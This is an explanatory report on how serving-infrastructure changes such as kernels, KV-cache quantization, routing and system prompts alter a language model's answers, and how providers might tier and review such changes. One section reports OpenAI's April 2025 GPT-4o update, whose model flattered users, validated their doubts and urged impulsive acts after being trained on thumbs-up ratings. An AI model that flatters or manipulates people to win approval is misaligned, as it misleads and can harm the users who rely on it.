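# Internal oversight of changes to the infrastructure that serves AI models

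## How a change to the serving infrastructure changes a model's answers

After training, a large language model is a fixed collection of numbers, called its weights. To offer the model to users, a company has to load the weights onto accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs), and run programs that take in requests and send back text. All the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer is called the serving stack.

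Providers change this stack constantly to save memory, shorten waiting times, adopt new chips or repair faults. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's engineers have rebuilt the company's inference engine around a new architecture twice since 2023. An inference engine is the program that runs the model on the accelerators and turns requests into tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. Alibaba's engine supports about 100 models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day.

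Some changes to the serving infrastructure alter a model's answers even though its weights stay the same. A serving change is any change that leaves the trained weights as they are, and storing those weights with fewer bits counts as one. A change to the trained weights themselves, such as further training, is a model update. Anyone overseeing serving changes has to know where, between the request and the answer, these changes can affect the text.

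### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat application, the model receives much more than the question. The application puts a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and the earlier turns of the conversation before the question, and attaches settings such as the reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. The product layer, the part of the stack nearest the user, consists of the system prompt, the default settings, the management of the conversation history and the agent harness (the program through which a model calls tools and works over many steps). An operator can reword a line of the system prompt, lower the default effort or drop old messages to save space. These changes affect the output directly, because the model reads a different text or writes less intermediate text before answering.

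The stack then splits the assembled text into tokens and chooses a machine. In Alibaba's engine, a load balancer picks a worker based on the request, the load on each worker and how much of the same text each worker already has in its cache. Workers can differ. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, with separate pools of servers for short and long inputs, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company says it holds the three platforms to strict equivalence standards but doesn't give the tolerances. Its routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the server that took the first one. A new routing rule can therefore alter a whole conversation even though every server runs as before, and one of the faults that Anthropic described in 2025 was of this kind.

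The engine on the chosen worker batches requests from several users and processes them together on the same hardware, because an accelerator that took them one at a time would waste much of its capacity. Operators decide how large a batch may grow and how the scheduler fills it. In practice, the other requests in a batch have some influence on a request's answer, although in the mathematics of the model they have none. The reasons require a little arithmetic to explain.

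The model next processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens pass through the model in parallel, and the engine saves intermediate results for each one in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Without this cache, the engine would have to recompute the whole history for every new token. An operator can split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. These options don't change the model's mathematics, but they do change how the engine groups its additions, as Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent*. For example, the engine groups additions differently when it prefills 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it prefills all 150.

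The KV cache grows with every token and takes up scarce accelerator memory, so it is an obvious candidate for quantization, which means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space but reduces the number of distinct bit patterns from 65,536 to at most 256. Most saved values therefore shift a little, and the model uses the shifted values at every later step of the answer. Operators quantize weights and running calculations in the same way. Some 8-bit schemes also let requests in the same batch affect each other. Xin and colleagues note that these schemes use one scaling factor for a whole batch of values, so a large number in one request changes how coarsely the engine rounds the values in the others.

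After prefill, the model enters decode, where it produces the answer one token at a time. Both phases run as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. A compiler translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip and may change the precision of some operations. For example, Google's compiler for its TPUs raises some operations from 16 to 32 bits by default, because the chip's vector unit works natively in 32. Changing the kernels, the compiler version or the type of chip can change the rounding when the same formula is computed.

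Each decode step ends with one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard conversion into probabilities. With z for the score and T for a setting called temperature, token i has the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The logarithm of this value at T = 1 is the token's log probability. The sampling code usually discards the unlikely tokens, then draws one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. At temperature zero, the code instead picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Changing the default temperature, a threshold or the code that sorts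 the candidates changes which tokens can appear.

Many operators speed up decode with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The method should not change greedy output. However, the large model now processes several positions at once instead of one, which is enough to change the rounding. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer who writes as monishver11 investigated a failing test in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. The test runs the same prompt with speculation (four tokens per check) and without it, and passes only if the text is identical. It failed intermittently, even with the engine's reproducibility mode switched on. This is one test on one type of GPU, but the test existed because the engine's developers assumed the outputs would match.

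Finally, safeguard classifiers can block a reply or cut it off. These are separate models that read the request, the answer or both. An operator can move a classifier's threshold, replace the classifier with a cheaper version or check the text less often as it streams out. The user may then see a refusal instead of an answer, or the reverse, even though the main model produced the same tokens as before. Classifiers also run on their own accelerators and have all the numerical sensitivities described above, so a small numerical difference can move a score from just under the threshold to just over it.

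### How rounding picks a word

Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 8 and 16 it is 0.0625, so the next number bf16 can represent after 10.0 is 10.0625.

A model asked whether a tenant may withhold rent might give its two highest scores for the first word of the answer to "Usually" (10.02) and "Yes" (10.00). In 32-bit arithmetic, greedy decoding picks "Usually". But bf16 can't represent any value between 10.0 and 10.0625, so both scores round to 10.0. The word is then chosen by a tie-breaking rule unrelated to the question, such as taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

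Now suppose that a different kernel adds the same numbers in another order, and the first score comes out as 10.035 before rounding. This is just above the halfway point, so it rounds up to 10.0625 and "Usually" wins again. Rounding has turned a change of 0.015 into a gap of 0.0625, and under greedy decoding that gap decides the word. With random sampling, the effect at this step is smaller. At T = 1, the exact scores give the two words odds of about 50.5 to 49.5 against each other and the tie gives 50 to 50, a difference few users could notice.

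However the first word was chosen, its token goes into the KV cache, and the model uses it to compute the second word. "Yes" is likely to be followed by reasons and "Usually" by conditions and exceptions, so by the third sentence the two tenants may be reading different advice. The model can qualify the first word later but cannot replace it.

Such near-ties occur in practice. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B repeatedly on the same exam question, using an Nvidia H100 GPU, greedy decoding and no other requests in the batch. At the 280th step, one token's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. Adjacent bf16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest possible difference. It reversed the order of two candidate tokens, and the outputs differed from that point on. The cause was the library routine that computed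 attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. When the team disabled that routine, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results.

### Why identical requests differ when nobody has changed anything

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that GPU parallelism does not cause most of the variation of this sort that users see. Many engineers had attributed it to thousands of GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which makes sums come out differently each time. But in a language model's normal forward pass, the order of addition rarely depends on which thread finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU with the same inputs, gives the same bits every time.

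The order of additions affects the result because computers round after each one. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 23.4 gives 1250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. The order can change from one request to the next because it depends on the batch size. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each request's sum to one core of the chip, which adds the terms in sequence. When the batch is small, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. This adds the same terms in a different order, so they round differently.

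*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of the other requests in the batch and its position among them. Many fast kernels are not batch-invariant. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a user who sends the same question twice gets, in effect, two slightly different computations. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind another open-source engine, SGLang, likewise names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

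Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, as is typical of a near-tie, and the answers diverged further at later near-ties. When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

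Two later findings complicate the explanation without overturning it. Xin and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels are not sufficient to prevent variation, because the engine also chooses which kernel to run, and with what parameters, based on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. The variation at the 280th step, described above, occurred at a batch size of one, so a single unstable library routine can make outputs vary even when requests are not batched together.

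Xin and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load, with greedy decoding and SGLang's standard settings. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The overall score stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. A benchmark average can therefore stay almost the same while individual users get different answers. When a model uses tools, it may also take a different action. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 test queries produced a different function call when only the shape of the batch changed.

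Commercial services also return different results for identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. A reviewer who compares answers from before and after a serving change will therefore find differences even if the change had no effect.

### What stable answers cost

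Batch-invariant kernels remove the influence of server load on a model's answers, but they slow generation. In its first demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short generations by Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 55, or 42 after some work on the attention kernel. The lab had made little effort to optimise, so these figures are better evidence that the method is feasible than of how much it will eventually slow generation.

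A year later, deterministic modes were still much slower than standard settings in the engines that operators use. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that the waiting time per output token in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM was 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as under the standard settings. The top of this range overstates the usual slowdown because it comes from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slower mode could process them, so the queue kept growing. Separately, Qi and colleagues found that their own method did the same work 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. For vLLM, a slowdown by a factor of two or more seems a fair estimate. The slowdown can also affect requests that don't need reproducible answers. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer joined ten that did not, the engine sent all eleven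 through the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56 percent. Operators of vLLM have to switch on batch-invariant mode themselves, and vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still marked it as a beta feature in November 2026.

Researchers are developing faster methods. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, and its latency is 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. To reach that speed, the operator must tune it to the expected traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for one workload took 4.17 times as long on another. BlockLock adds less than one percent overhead to ordinary PyTorch batching, but it guarantees identical output only for a fixed batch size on fixed hardware and software.

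These guarantees hold only within one configuration. A provider that uses them gets the same answer to the same question at any hour, but when it installs new kernels or moves to another chip, it may get a different set of answers that are just as stable. Reproducibility makes the effect of a serving change easier to see but does not prevent it. The GSM8K scores also show no visible gain in average accuracy, so a provider with a queue of paying users might understandably leave the mode off.

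### Whose change is it?

From the outside, changes to the weights, the kernels and the system prompt all look like a change in the model. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitor commercial services, deliberately don't try to distinguish between the sources of a change, since any systematic difference can break an application or spoil an experiment. The difficulty is greater with open-weight models, because many companies serve the same model under one name. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that this name doesn't sufficiently identify the service, because providers of the "same" model differ in quantization, context limits, safety wrappers and much else, and the service can also vary over time.

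A provider's reviewers have to check different things after a model update than after an infrastructure change. After a model update, they need to find out what the new model can do and how it behaves. An infrastructure change, such as a new kernel or a smaller cache format, is supposed to change nothing that a user would notice, so reviewers can run the same weights on the old and new stacks and check whether the answers match within some tolerance. This is mostly a job for people who understand numerical error, though they need help from safety staff if the word that changes is the one that begins a refusal.

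Product-layer changes, such as adding a line to the system prompt, are also serving changes because they don't change the model's weights. Product teams make them to get different answers, so the reviewer has to check that the change did only what the team intended, rather than that the answers stayed the same. This requires knowledge of the product and a broad set of evaluations more than knowledge of floating-point formats.

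The experience of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, suggests that oversight should cover the product layer as well as engines and chips. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a fault that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a system-prompt instruction to write less. The company says its inference layer was unaffected, so a review of that layer alone would not have found the problem. System prompts are also unusually easy to alter. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok model with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

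A change can also affect systems that belong to more than one team. Anthropic says the fault that discarded the model's reasoning arose at the intersection of Claude Code's context management, the company's programming interface and the model's extended thinking. The change began as an efficiency measure for sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It affected what the model could remember of its own work, which a reviewer of model behaviour would have wanted to know, but the people responsible for caching would have seen it as a matter of cost and speed.

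## Deciding which changes need review

To decide which serving changes need review, an organisation needs facts that the team making a change may not have, such as which other models run on the same code and which safety tests relied on the old setting. It has to collect these facts in advance, because nobody will gather them for every change in a busy week.

### An inventory of the stack

Banks keep inventories of the models they use to estimate credit losses and other risks. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US banking agencies call this common industry practice. They consider an inventory effective if it has enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

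An AI provider needs more than a list of models. It also has to list the components of the serving stack.

| Component | What the entry should record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Engine code and libraries | Version of each, and the kernels in use | An updated library picks a different kernel |
| Compiler | Version and precision options | A new version has new defaults |
| Hardware pools | Chip type, models loaded, input lengths accepted | Replacement machines join the pool |
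| Routing rules | Conditions, destinations, shares of traffic | Heavy load pushes requests into another pool |
| Feature flags (switches that turn code on or off without a new release) | Current value for each group of users | Someone flips a flag by hand |
| System prompts and default settings | Full text and values for each product | A product team edits them without telling the engineers |
| Safeguard classifiers | Version, threshold, the text they read | They run on the same engine as the main model |

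Each entry needs to name an owner (the person or team responsible for the component) and link to the models and products that depend on it. The links matter because one component can affect many models at once. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a similar concern, aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A shared compiler can create the same kind of risk in a serving stack.

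The inventory should also describe what is running, which may differ from what the teams believe they installed. A script can read the versions and flag values from every server each hour and compare them with the approved changes. A mismatch means someone made a change without recording it or a recorded change failed to reach some servers.

### The change record

Suppose a provider wants to save memory by storing its KV cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16. Its chat model has 80 layers and saves 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, or 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes each, these take up about 0.33 megabytes, so the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. At one byte each, the cache takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the same memory can hold twice as many conversations. The weights, prompts and sampling settings do not change.

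The inference team can describe this change in one line of code, but a reviewer needs to know much more. European bank supervisors have recently had to work out what a useful record contains. Under the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), from the European Banking Authority, a bank that changes a rating system (a model that grades borrowers by credit risk) would have to give the reason and say whether the change corrects a known deficiency. It would also have to document how the change moves borrowers between grades, and why it chose one class of review over another. For the 8-bit cache, a comparable record might look like this:

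| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and owner | KV cache format in the inference engine; inference team |
| Old and new value | bf16; an 8-bit format with separate scaling factors for each request |
| Reason | Too little memory for long conversations; no fault in the old format |
| Expected effect on answers | Approximate, with small shifts in log probabilities |
| Models and routes | The main chat model, on every hardware pool |
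| Safeguards | Classifiers use the same engine but keep their 16-bit caches |
| Earlier evaluations | All safety evaluations of the model ran with a 16-bit cache |
| Tests | Named tests, with limits written down before the first run |
| Way back | A feature flag; the engine then recomputes the cache of open conversations |
| Review tier | The proposed tier, and the name of the person outside the team who agreed to it |
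| Notice | What customers will learn, and when |

The inventory helps a team notice what it might change by accident, as the entry on safeguards shows. If the cache format is set for the whole engine, a team thinking only of the chat model may switch the classifiers to 8 bits as well. The team should record its limits before it sees any results, because afterward it will be tempted to judge those results acceptable.

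### Six questions

A reviewer can sort most changes by asking six questions in order.

1. Can the change alter the output distribution, that is, the probabilities of the different answers a user might receive? A new billing dashboard can't. A new way of filling batches can. If the team doesn't know, the reviewer should assume that it can.

2. Does the team intend the new computation to be exact, approximate or different? A new attention kernel should compute the same formula, so any difference beyond ordinary rounding noise is a fault. An 8-bit cache is an approximation, and somebody has to decide how much error to accept. A new line in the system prompt is supposed to produce different answers.

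3. Which models and routes share the component? Under the EBA's draft, a bank that makes one change to several rating systems must assess the effect on each system separately. The same rule suits a serving stack, since a kernel that is harmless for a large chat model may shift the scores of a small classifier.

4. Does the change touch a safeguard? Classifier thresholds and refusal instructions in a system prompt are obvious cases. A routing rule also counts if it determines which requests pass through a classifier.

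5. Does the change invalidate earlier safety evaluations? Evaluators test a model on one configuration, and their results carry over to another only if someone has grounds to think that the two behave alike. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats "instability under change" as a risk category of its own, because a product can pass its tests and then degrade after an update to a prompt template or a document collection.

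6. How fast can the provider undo the change? Flipping a flag may take minutes, while bringing back a retired pool of chips may take weeks.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a firm "no" to the first makes the others unnecessary. Reversibility comes last because it is the most likely to make a team overconfident. A one-minute rollback does little good if nobody notices the fault for a month, and it can't take back advice a user has already followed. Being easy to reverse may justify releasing a change sooner, but it shouldn't move a change that touches a safeguard into a lighter review tier.

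### How other fields sort changes

IT service management, the discipline of running an organisation's computer systems, commonly distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is a familiar, low-risk task that follows a procedure approved in advance. A normal change gets its own assessment and approval. In an emergency, such as an outage or an attack, staff act after a shortened approval and complete the paperwork later. A provider can use these categories for its servers, but reviewers in such a scheme usually focus on the risk of interruptions, so they may miss a change that makes the model's answers worse while the service stays fast and available.

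The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more relevant scheme, for medical devices containing AI. A company selling such a device would normally need a new authorisation for each significant change. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan describing future changes, their risks, and the methods and acceptance criteria it will use to test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new authorisation. The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

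The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version, gives an example that resembles the 8-bit cache. An imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time, and its plan allows the maker to speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. (Sensitivity is the share of real cancers the system finds, and specificity is the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked.) The maker retrains the software, which becomes 20 percent faster with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original, so it only needs to document the change. Changing the dose of the imaging drug as well would require a new submission, because the plan didn't include that.

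An AI provider could use such plans internally. Its reviewers could approve a range of batch limits between two tested values, and engineers could then change the limit within that range without further review. The FDA's advice to include only a few specific changes that the maker can verify seems sound here too, since a plan that covered "performance improvements" would cover almost anything. The comparison is weaker for measurement, because the imaging system has one task and two agreed measures of success, while a general chat model has thousands of uses and no short list of metrics that would reveal damage to all of them.

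The FDA also requires the company to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the changes, and to consider their collective effect. Software teams easily overlook this comparison. Suppose a provider lets each change lower a test score by up to half a point relative to the previous version. Ten changes could then lower the score by five points even though each one passed. Comparing every version with a fixed reference stack prevents this slow decline.

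On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve guidance already mentioned. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. The consultancy KPMG reported that the agencies expected to issue a request for information on AI models, including those two kinds. Although the guidance does not set rules for language models, even inside a bank, its idea of materiality is still useful. The agencies judge how much a model matters by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, and ask for more rigorous oversight where it matters more. By the same reasoning, a change to a model with a hundred million users deserves more attention than the same change to an internal prototype.

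The European rules sort changes more explicitly. A bank needs its supervisor's permission for a material change. For a less important change it must give at least two months' notice, and for a minor one it can notify the supervisor afterwards. Whatever its description, a change can count as material if it lowers the bank's risk-weighted exposures past a numerical threshold. These exposures help determine how much capital the bank must hold. Chat models have no equivalent single figure, and a provider that ships changes every day can't wait two months for each one.

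Two rules in the EBA's draft would also suit AI providers. First, a bank may not split a change to stay below a threshold. If it applies a new method to some types of collateral first and to others later, it must add up the effects, although it can get an exception for a phased plan that lasts more than a year. Likewise, a provider that moves one hardware pool after another to an 8-bit cache should count this as one change. Second, a bank must notify the supervisor before it removes a validation test without replacing it or lowers the pass mark, but it can report a stricter test afterwards. Providers should apply the same rule to the tolerances of their own tests. Otherwise, a team whose change has failed could loosen the limit until it passes.

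### Four tiers

With these rules, the six questions lead to four tiers. Each change goes into the strictest tier that any of its answers requires.

| Tier | Which changes | What should happen before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Those that can't alter outputs, or that stay within a range reviewers have already approved | The owner files the record and runs the automated tests |
| Equivalence test | Those that the team intends to be exact | The changed stack matches the reference stack within a tolerance fixed in advance, for every model that shares the component |
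| Behaviour review | Those that approximate or deliberately alter answers but leave safeguards and safety evaluations intact | Someone outside the team examines how answers change in each main type of use |
| Safety review | Those that touch a safeguard or put an earlier safety evaluation in doubt | Safety staff approve the change after repeating the relevant evaluations on the new stack |

An exact change may affect the infrastructure a classifier runs on, even if the change wasn't intended for the classifier. Engineers should then test the classifier as a separate model. If its scores stay within tolerance, the change needs no safety review. Otherwise, the team must fix the fault or send the change to the strictest tier.

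Emergency changes need a separate process. When engineers discover a security hole in the inference engine, waiting for a full review may do more harm than deploying an imperfect patch. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A provider could also set a deadline for reviewing the patch after deployment, since an emergency patch that works tends to stay in place.

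### Five changes, sorted

The 8-bit KV cache goes to safety review because the model's safety evaluations all ran with a 16-bit cache. The loss of precision may be harmless, but the change is in the strictest tier because nobody can tell from the number format alone whether the model will still refuse the same requests.

Moving a tenth of the traffic from one hardware pool to another only has to be recorded, provided both pools have passed the equivalence test for that model and the shift stays within an approved range. A new setting that could send requests to servers prepared for a different kind of input is outside that range, and engineers have to test it.

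A compiler upgrade belongs in the equivalence tier because the team intends it to be exact. It tends to affect many models at once, including classifiers, so it may require many tests, though each one is simple.

A one-line edit to the system prompt needs a behaviour review, and its small size doesn't justify a lighter tier, as the complaints about Claude Code showed. If the line concerns what the model may refuse or how it should treat users in distress, the edit touches a safeguard and needs a safety review. Prompt edits need review even though they are among the easiest changes to undo, so reversibility shouldn't decide the tier.

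When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced an automatic picker that routed each query to a model, and users could no longer choose older models such as GPT-4o. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users believed the invisible picker was sending all their queries to cheaper, less capable models. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring back GPT-4o and start to display which model was answering.

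Platformer reports no measurement of where users' queries went, so this is evidence only of what they suspected. The launch also introduced new models and a new picker and removed old favourites, so it's unclear how much the picker contributed to the complaints. Still, the complaints show that users may care a great deal about a decision they can't see.

Judged by the six questions, a routing rule of this kind deliberately changes outputs and affects every user whose queries it handles. The models it chooses between may also refuse different requests, and evaluators may have tested each model separately without testing conversations where one model answers the first turn and another the second. The rule therefore needs a safety review when the provider introduces it. Reviewers could then approve a range within which engineers may adjust the rule, provided every model that might receive a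 request has passed the relevant evaluations.

### When a routine change exposes a fault

The tiers depend on what a team knows about its own change, but the damage may come from a fault elsewhere. On 29 August 2025, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic increased the number of requests that an existing fault was sending to the wrong servers. Under the four tiers, this change could easily have passed with only a record. An engineer who believed all the servers gave equivalent answers would have answered the six questions honestly but incorrectly.

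A provider's routine change may also break something that only the customer tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies building on hosted models set their own limits for each kind of risk, such as perfect compliance with a data format and no security violations in generated code. In a small trial with 25 prompts, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness in the model's answers could explain the result equally well.

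Giving every change a full review would require many reviewers and delay repairs. Suppose a provider makes 500 serving changes a month and a full review takes two people a day. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 working days a month, or about 50 full-time reviewers. If only a tenth of the changes need full review, five reviewers would be enough. The EBA (2026) decided in its new draft to require prior approval for fewer changes. A main reason was that so many changes had needed approval that banks had to wait a long time to correct deficiencies in their models. Supervisors also had less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. A backlog at an AI company would delay repairs in the same way.

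More reviewers probably would not have caught the load-balancing problem either. A person reading the change would have seen an ordinary adjustment of traffic, because the fault wasn't in the change itself. Testing the assumption behind the change is more likely to catch such a problem. The record for a routine routing change could include the assumption that every server able to receive these requests gives equivalent answers, and an automated test could check this on the live pools every day. The test uses some accelerator time but almost none of the reviewers' time, so a provider can run it for changes in any tier.

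A provider can also pick some routine changes at random and review them in full. This shows how often teams choose too light a tier, though it will rarely catch a particular fault before release. If 2 percent of routine changes are in the wrong tier, 25 random reviews have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, and 150 have about a 95 percent chance.

Some of these errors will be less innocent than the one in the load-balancing case. The owner of a change usually wants to release it and is also best placed to describe it as exact or harmless. The EBA's draft addresses this by requiring the bank's internal validation function to assess the bank's proposed class for the change.

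## Who reviews a change and who can stop it

Several functions at an AI company have to take part in reviewing serving changes, because few people understand numerical error, users' habits and misuse equally well. A bank's validation staff work separately from the people who build its models and can disagree with them, but no single team at an AI company could do the same for every serving change. The company has to decide in advance which functions can block a release and which can only advise.

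### What each function can judge

AI companies publish little about how they divide this work, so the table below is based on what each job involves rather than on any company's organisation chart.

| Function | What its staff can judge | What they are badly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engineering | Whether the new code computes what its authors intended, and what it saves | Whether a small numerical error matters to a user |
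| Site reliability (the engineers who keep the service running) | Load, delays, error rates and the way back to the old version | The quality of answers that arrive on time |
| Model evaluation | How answers and scores differ between the old and new stacks | Uses that no test covers |
| Safety and safeguards | Whether refusals and classifiers still work, and which earlier safety results no longer apply | Whether a saving justifies some loss of ordinary quality |
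| Security | Who can alter a component, and whether one customer's data could reach another | Whether an authorised change is a good one |
| Product | What users notice and value | Rare harms, and faults in shared components |
| Legal and compliance | Promises in contracts and duties to give notice | Whether the measurements behind a claim are sound |
| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the process in past changes | Whether to release today's change |
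| Senior safety committee | How much risk the company should accept when its staff disagree | Technical details that reach it only in summary |

Internal auditors should leave the approval of releases to others and examine samples of changes afterwards, because otherwise they would be auditing their own decisions. A senior safety committee can't read hundreds of changes a month. It is more useful for making the final decision on disputes, under whatever formal mandate the company's policies give it.

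Among reviewers, evaluators and safety staff come closest to judging the model's answers. Their findings protect users only if someone is required to act on them, and no one was required to do so in a launch that OpenAI later described in detail.

### A launch that some testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This was a model update, but the people who approve a serving change can face the same decision.

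OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new model version went through at the time. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Internal experts talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

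At OpenAI, a failed safety evaluation could block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

The update combined several changes to training, each beneficial-looking when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

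Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The deployment process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive test results, despite these testers' concerns, and has since said this was the wrong decision.

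The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The A/B result deserved less weight than it received. One of its measures was the thumbs-up rating, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would do well on it whether or not its answers were good. The offline evaluations didn't have this weakness, but none of them measured sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only relevant warning the company had.

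A workable rule is to delay a launch briefly, perhaps by two working days, when an expert tester has doubts, so that evaluators can try to turn the impression into a test. Two days would have been enough to write some prompts that invite flattery and compare the old and new answers. A company that stopped a launch over every doubt would release very little, because people who spend days with a new model will nearly always find something odd about it.

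OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users willing to give feedback. The account uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the launch decision. It is also unclear whether anyone involved was responsible for arguing the testers' side or had the power to insist on it.

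### Peer review, change boards and vetoes

Software companies commonly rely on peer review with automated gates. A second engineer, usually from the same team, reads the change, and automated tests block it if it fails them. Many older organisations instead use a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that approves significant changes before release. A provider could also appoint a risk owner, one named manager who decides whether a change goes ahead and is accountable for the result, and give a separate team a veto over that decision.

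The best-known evidence on these arrangements comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. It asked how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly staff restored service after a failure, and what percentage of changes failed. It sorted the answers into four groups, from low to elite performers. In the low group, 46 to 60 percent of changes failed, compared with 0 to 15 percent in each of the other three.

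Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower failure rate, the benefit its supporters claim. They think extra approvals slow releases, so teams release their work in larger, riskier batches. Respondents who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. DORA recommends review by another member of the team, supported by automated tests.

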